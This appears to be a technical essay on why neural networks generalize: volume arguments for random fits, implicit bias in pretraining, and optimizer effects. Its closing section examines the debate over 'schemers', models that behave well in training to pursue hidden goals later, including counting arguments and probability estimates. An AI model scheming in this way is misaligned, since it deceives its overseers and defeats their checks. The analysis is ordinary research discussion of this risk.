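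Depth helps because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, each additional layer typically halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger. After ten layers the ratio is about one in a thousand, so if the true matrix has rank one, almost all random fits have nearly the right structure. The effect is much slower in wider networks, and with 100 units per layer it takes roughly 1,400 layers to reach the same ratio.

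The theorems assume, among other things, a target of rank one, a normalized factorization and an anti-symmetric activation function, meaning that flipping the sign of a unit's input flips the sign of its output. Linear units meet this last condition, but max(0, ·) units do not. Anti-symmetry matters because recovering single entries of a matrix is equivalent to predicting outputs for inputs at right angles to one another. With an anti-symmetric activation and no biases, an infinitely wide random network gives unrelated outputs for such inputs. With max(0, ·) units the outputs have a correlation of 0.32, so knowing one helps predict another, if only its likely sign.

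### Continuous weights and wrong labels

Buzaglo and colleagues' argument relies on weights that are exactly zero. If weights can take any value in an interval, the probability of drawing exactly zero is zero. They handled such continuous weights only for networks with one hidden layer, and only by assuming that the data lie at least a minimum distance from the teacher's boundaries. For Gaussian data, that distance was so small that the result was no better than the one for rounded weights.

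Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction for networks of any depth with max(0, ·) units. The student has width *W* and depth *D*, its weights are uniform between −*M* and *M*, and a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* can reproduce the target closely. Instead of exact copies of the small network, they count near copies:

1. In each layer, *w* units carry the small network's computation. Their weights may vary slightly around the small network's values.
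2. Every other unit receives a strongly negative bias and only weak signals from the carrying units, so its total input is negative and it outputs exactly zero.
3. Because those units output zero, the weights on the connections leaving them can take any value.

For *w* = 10 and *W* = 1,000, a layer has a million weights, and 990,000 of them are completely free. Over the whole network, only about *wWD* weights have to stay within narrow ranges. A bad setting that is wrong on a share *t* of inputs survives *n* examples with probability at most e^(−*tn*). Bad settings therefore become a negligible part of the volume once *tn* is well above *wWD* times a factor for the narrowness of those ranges. Small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so in general that factor increases with *d*. The resulting error is of order

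*wdWD* / *n*

up to logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. With *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the network has about ten million weights.

Their second theorem allows *m* of the labels to be wrong, even if an adversary chooses them. No small correct network fits such data, so the proof adds a device that produces a narrow spike at each wrong label and leaves other predictions alone. The combined network is still small enough to have many near copies, provided that the weights may be large enough to make the spikes sharp. The device appears only in the proof, and a random fit need not contain it. The error is then of order

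*W*(*wD* + *m*)*d* / *n*

If a fixed share of labels is wrong, this suggests tempered overfitting. But the formula multiplies that share by *W* and *d*, so for the network above it gives no guarantee if even one label in 1,000 is wrong. The theorem therefore shows that random fits can generalize despite some memorization, but it doesn't show that wide networks can do so with realistic amounts of noise.

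### Whether the results conflict

On the face of it, the experiments and theorems disagree about both width and depth:

| Result | Random weights | Target | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein (experiment) | Uniform | Two classes of images | Little effect | Worse |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | A fixed set of values, including zero | A narrow network | Weaker guarantee | Weaker guarantee |
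| Alexander and colleagues | Continuous | A matrix of rank one | Falls to chance | Better |
| Madhow and Wang | Uniform | A small max(0, ·) network | Weaker guarantee | Weaker guarantee |

The results on width do not contradict each other. Both guarantees need more examples as the student widens, so for a fixed training set they no longer ensure generalization once the student is wide enough. The theorem on matrix factorization describes what happens in the limit, as width grows and the training set stays fixed. The activation function cannot explain the whole difference, since the theorem for rounded weights also covers linear units. The number of examples per unit of width matters more.

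Generalization also depends on the target. The only bias left in a very wide random network is toward giving similar inputs similar outputs. This bias helps with images of digits, because two zeros look more alike than a zero and a seven, and it can explain why guess and check did not lose accuracy as Peleg and Hein widened their networks. It doesn't help with filling in a matrix one entry at a time, because no two inputs resemble each other.

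The results on depth differ for a similar reason. The product of many random matrices is nearly rank-one, which is ideal for a rank-one target, but there is no reason to expect the same structure to suit photographs. The weaker guarantees for deep student networks do not show that depth hurts generalization, because they are upper bounds on the error, and an upper bound can grow while the error falls.

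The theorems also apply to larger datasets than the experiments can test. A function chosen by coin flips fits 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 attempts, 32 examples once in about four billion, and 100 examples once in about 10³⁰. Random networks fit structured data more often than this, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is why the experiments stopped at about 32 images. In the example above, the guarantee required more than 14,000 examples even for the narrowest student, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Peleg and Hein did find indirect support for the assumption that a small network with good weights exists for their task. Their narrowest network generalized well after training on 400 images.

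Small samples may also exaggerate the importance of gradient descent. A rule that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of fitting 16 examples, but only a 0.003% chance of fitting 100. With 16 images, many mediocre rules fit the data, so a learner with an additional preference has a large advantage. By the logic of exhaustive learning, random fits should improve as more examples eliminate the mediocre rules, at a rate that depends on the distribution of accuracies among random networks.

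On full-sized datasets, researchers have to use Gaussian processes in place of guess and check. Lee, Novak and their colleagues found that these perform about as well as trained fully connected networks but much worse than tuned convolutional ones. The volume hypothesis is therefore most plausible for very wide, fully connected networks, and it explains the least about the architectures that recognize images best.

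## What the theory can and cannot say about large language models

The volume hypothesis, like most earlier explanations, concerns networks that fit all their training data, which large language models seldom do. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as worked math problems.

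### Pretraining without interpolation

Pretraining often passes over the text only about once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the loss on it before the weights are updated measures performance on unseen data. The sum of these losses is the prequential code length that Blier and Ollivier used. The gap between training and test loss is usually small, which leaves little to explain by an implicit bias.

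The loss also cannot reach zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. If the next word is equally likely to be either of two words, the best model gives each a probability of one half, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Much of the theory of implicit bias therefore does not apply to pretraining. Minimum-norm results describe perfect fits, and the margin theorems in Vardi's survey apply when training drives the loss toward zero. The original puzzle arises mainly in fine-tuning, where a model with billions of weights may see only thousands of examples.

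In pretraining, many weight settings can have the same loss on ordinary text but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. This raises the question of what determines which of them training finds. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using strings that contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The model has to fill in one hidden bracket. One network adds up the visible brackets and supplies whichever kind is missing. Another gets the same answers from a large number of random features, in effect by memorizing. Both have zero loss, but only the first has learned a feature that is useful if the next task is to measure the imbalance in strings where the numbers of opening and closing brackets can differ.

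Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest perfect solution for a one-layer transformer almost certainly solves the new task, given enough examples. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions.

### Equal loss, different models

They also looked for such differences in trained models with up to 730 million weights. They generated text from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Then they tested whether a linear classifier could read hidden grammatical categories from each model's internal features.

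| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of probabilities predicts the text perfectly, but its features are the least useful. On a third task, the spoiled model was again about five points worse, and its Hessian trace was more than twice as large.

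Bad solutions with nearly optimal loss therefore exist, but ordinary training avoids these particular ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because of the noise from random batches, which never disappears because the loss never reaches zero. They proved that this noise makes stochastic gradient descent drift toward flatter solutions, much as random label errors do in smaller models. But their theorem assumes tiny steps and a model that already predicts optimally, and it does not cover AdamW, which they used to train their transformers.

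Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually end up similar by ordinary measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs and found that benchmark accuracy at each model size was mostly consistent. In the two outlier runs, the loss had suddenly spiked. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to each token. Models with different seeds first converged, then diverged, then slowly converged again, but the smaller models never completed the last stage. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so similar averages can hide differences on unusual inputs.

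### Training settings and later learning

Changing the training settings has clearer effects than changing the seed. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on six reasoning datasets. The best setting for pretraining was usually not the best for the fine-tuned model:

| Model design | Tokens per weight | Weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
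|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A model with a worse pretraining loss can be the better starting point. In this setting, weight decay has little to do with closing a generalization gap. Han and colleagues found that weight decay made a model's internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, among other effects, but they offer this only as a possible explanation.

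Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, relate the damage to curvature. After long pretraining the slope of the loss is small, so if fine-tuning moves the weights a distance *d* in a direction with curvature κ, the pretraining loss rises by about

½κ*d*²

With *d* = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.2 if the curvature is 40 and by 0.1 if it is 20. Watts and colleagues therefore pretrained small models with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors flat solutions. In one comparison, they fine-tuned two models with 60 million weights on computer code until both had learned it equally well. The pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the model pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 in the one pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization. The advantage remained when they compared models with the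 same pretraining loss.

They then took a model with a billion weights, already trained on four trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion using the method. Compared with standard training on the same number of additional tokens, this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on math problems and by 40% after rounding the weights to four bits. Consistent with this, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that one model began to forget much more just when its pretraining step size fell and its sharpness grew.

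These experiments changed the training method directly, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. But their results concern fine-tuning and rounding, which both change the weights, and a flat solution is by definition one that tolerates small changes to the weights. They do not show that flatness improves behavior on unfamiliar text. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the ordinary validation loss predicted which fine-tuned models judges would prefer, but flatness did not.

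### What the choice of optimizer changes

Most of the exact theory describes plain gradient descent, which the developers of leading language models do not appear to use. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring models on one index, and every optimizer their developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows how much this can matter even when the network fits the training data perfectly. The task has seven "input languages", each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. The network has to map each number to the same answer whatever the language and channel, but it trains on only 14 of the 49 language-channel pairings. It can memorize those pairings separately, or translate every language into a shared internal code, which would also solve the other 35.

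Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted the 14 pairings, but only the one trained with gradient descent gave correct answers for the rest. Its shared layer had a rank of about four, the minimum needed for the task, while the Muon network's had a much higher rank. Saxe and colleagues had shown that gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, and Dragutinović and colleagues argue that this leads it through simpler solutions first. Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and skips those solutions.

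This does not make gradient descent better in general. In another of their experiments, each handwritten digit came with a pixel whose position also revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape than Muon did, and it did better on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because gradient descent concentrated on the pixel, which was the stronger clue.

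The evidence from larger models favors Muon. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained language models with 124 and 354 million weights. The Muon models handled typing errors better and learned instruction-following data better, even though Adam did the fine-tuning in every case. Their internal features were also more varied. But the researchers gave the models equal training budgets without matching their losses, and Muon trains faster, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the text better rather than from reaching a better solution among those that fit equally well. They did prove that Muon reaches a larger average margin than Adam at the same loss, but only for an idealized one-layer classifier.

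Different optimizers also leave lasting differences in the weights. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Muon spreads the strength of a weight matrix over more patterns than Adam does, and switching optimizers for fine-tuning can disrupt what the model has learned. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues conclude that designers should choose an optimizer partly for the solutions it tends to reach, as they already do with architectures. Nobody can yet reliably predict which solutions an optimizer will reach in a large language model.

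### Measuring an implicit bias directly

If theorists cannot derive a bias, they may still be able to measure it. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, from May 2026, treats a trained network as if it had minimized the loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two slopes must cancel:

slope of the penalty = −(slope of the loss)

Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is ½(*w* − 3)², but training stops at *w* = 2. The slope of the loss there is −1. If the hidden penalty has the form ½λ*w*², its slope there is 2λ. The two slopes must cancel for the loss plus the penalty to have its minimum at *w* = 2, so λ must be ½. A network with a million weights gives a million such equations, all with the same λ. If no value of λ comes close to satisfying them all, the penalty has the wrong form.

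The researchers first tested the method on networks trained with known penalties. It recovered medium-sized penalties accurately but had trouble with very small and very large ones. They also tested it on early stopping in a linear model with ten weights, where theory gives the exact hidden penalty as a symmetric table of 55 different numbers. One training run supplies only ten equations, but runs on ten different datasets were enough to recover the table.

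A simpler penalty with ten numbers, fitted to a single run, reproduced the final weights exactly, although it was not the penalty that theory predicts. A penalty can therefore match the result of one training run without being the real bias.

Dropout was a harder test because nobody has an exact formula for its effect in deep networks. In networks trained on MNIST, a penalty on squared weights accounted for only a small part of the remaining slope, and replacing dropout with the estimated penalty did not restore the original test performance. This negative result is useful because, for linear models, theorists had derived a version of this penalty that adapts to the data. The researchers have not yet shown that the method can identify an unknown bias in a large network, and they did not try it on language models.

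### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues propose that the field aim instead for a "learning mechanics", a theory that predicts averages over many weights and examples, such as the test loss or the sharpness, and is judged by experiment rather than by worst-case proofs. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than by the path of each molecule.

The theory's best practical result concerns step size. Under the usual settings, the best step size shrinks as a network widens. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best value stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune the step size on a small model and use the same value for a large one. The scaling laws, which describe how test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, are so far empirical, since nobody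 can reliably calculate the exponents in advance.

A general theory would be easier to find if different networks had similar biases, and Simon and colleagues collect evidence that they do. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images when trained with the same data, computation and recipe. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, though the strength of this similarity depends on how it is measured. The evidence seems to conflict with the optimizer experiments, but the two are compatible if networks agree on common inputs and differ on unusual ones.

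The program has a large gap on the question most central to this history. The central-flow equations predict the path of full-batch training well, but Simon and colleagues write that it "remains to understand" how changes to the path affect the resulting network. Their open questions include whether deep learning minimizes any precise kind of complexity, why lower curvature sometimes improves generalization, and why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models.

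Skeptics object that decades of work have produced no such theory, and that the models theorists can solve are much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that experiments on modern networks are recent, and that partial theories can be useful before a complete one exists. The step-size result supports the second point, but there are few other examples. Other skeptics say that the field needs a theory of data instead. The no-free-lunch theorem partly supports them, because a bias helps only if it suits the data. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs both.

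A more basic limit is that a theory that predicts average behavior may not predict how a particular model will respond to an unusual input. Simon and colleagues largely leave the question of what a network's internal features mean to interpretability research, which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks.

### Arguments about hidden goals

Claims about inductive bias also appear in a debate over whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well during training only because it expects good behavior to help it pursue some other goal later. An honest model and a schemer could have the same training loss, so the answer depends on which of them training would favor.

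In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that simplicity favors schemers. An honest model has to contain a description of what its developers want, or at least a pointer to it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out that it should behave well for now. Hubinger also noted that this extra reasoning takes computation, which counts against schemers.

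The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined such arguments at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The strict counting argument is that more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior, so training will probably find a schemer. Carlsmith gave more weight to a looser version, that scheming should be taken seriously because it could arise in many ways. He thought the benefit of a simpler goal was probably small, since a capable model already has the concepts it needs to represent the intended one. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained by standard methods.

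Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually succeed on new data. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Hubinger answered that one should count the ways of implementing a behavior rather than the behaviors themselves, and that such a count correctly predicts generalization.

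Research on random networks supports Belrose and Pope against the strict argument. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others, so it is wrong to count functions as if they were equally likely. But Hubinger's answer is also sound, because the volume results come from counting weight settings, and they do predict generalization in some cases. The failure of the strict argument does not show that schemers are rare.

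Description lengths make the disagreement clearer. Suppose, as an idealization, that each extra bit in a model's description halves its probability. Naming one goal out of 2ᵏ takes about *k* bits, so each of those goals has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, and together they weigh no more than a single goal that needs no description. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, this holds for all possible goals added together. The freedom to have any goal therefore gives schemers no unlimited advantage. What matters is whether describing the intended goal takes more bits than the additional machinery for scheming:

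| Bits to specify the intended goal | Extra bits for scheming | Largest possible weight of all schemers, relative to the honest model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | About 1/1,000 |
| 30 | 20 | About 1,000 |

Nobody has measured either number in a neural network. We can only guess which is larger, and small errors change the answer enormously. Real networks also follow this idealized rule only roughly. The bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used limits the probability of complex functions but does not guarantee that every simple function is likely.

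Another reason success at generalization is weak evidence here is that the theorems limit only the average error on inputs like those in training. A guarantee of 1% error allows any behavior on one input in a thousand, and a schemer would misbehave only in rare situations or in ones that training never included. Mingard and colleagues compared functions only by their answers on a test set, so an honest model and a careful schemer would count as identical.

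Volume may not determine which solution training finds, even in principle, because the optimizer also selects among solutions. If training fits simple patterns first, a model might learn to do what its developers want before it is capable of scheming, and further training might not change that. It might equally learn a crude substitute for the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues' networks did when they relied on one simple feature and ignored better ones. Experiments on small networks have produced both kinds of outcome, depending on the data.
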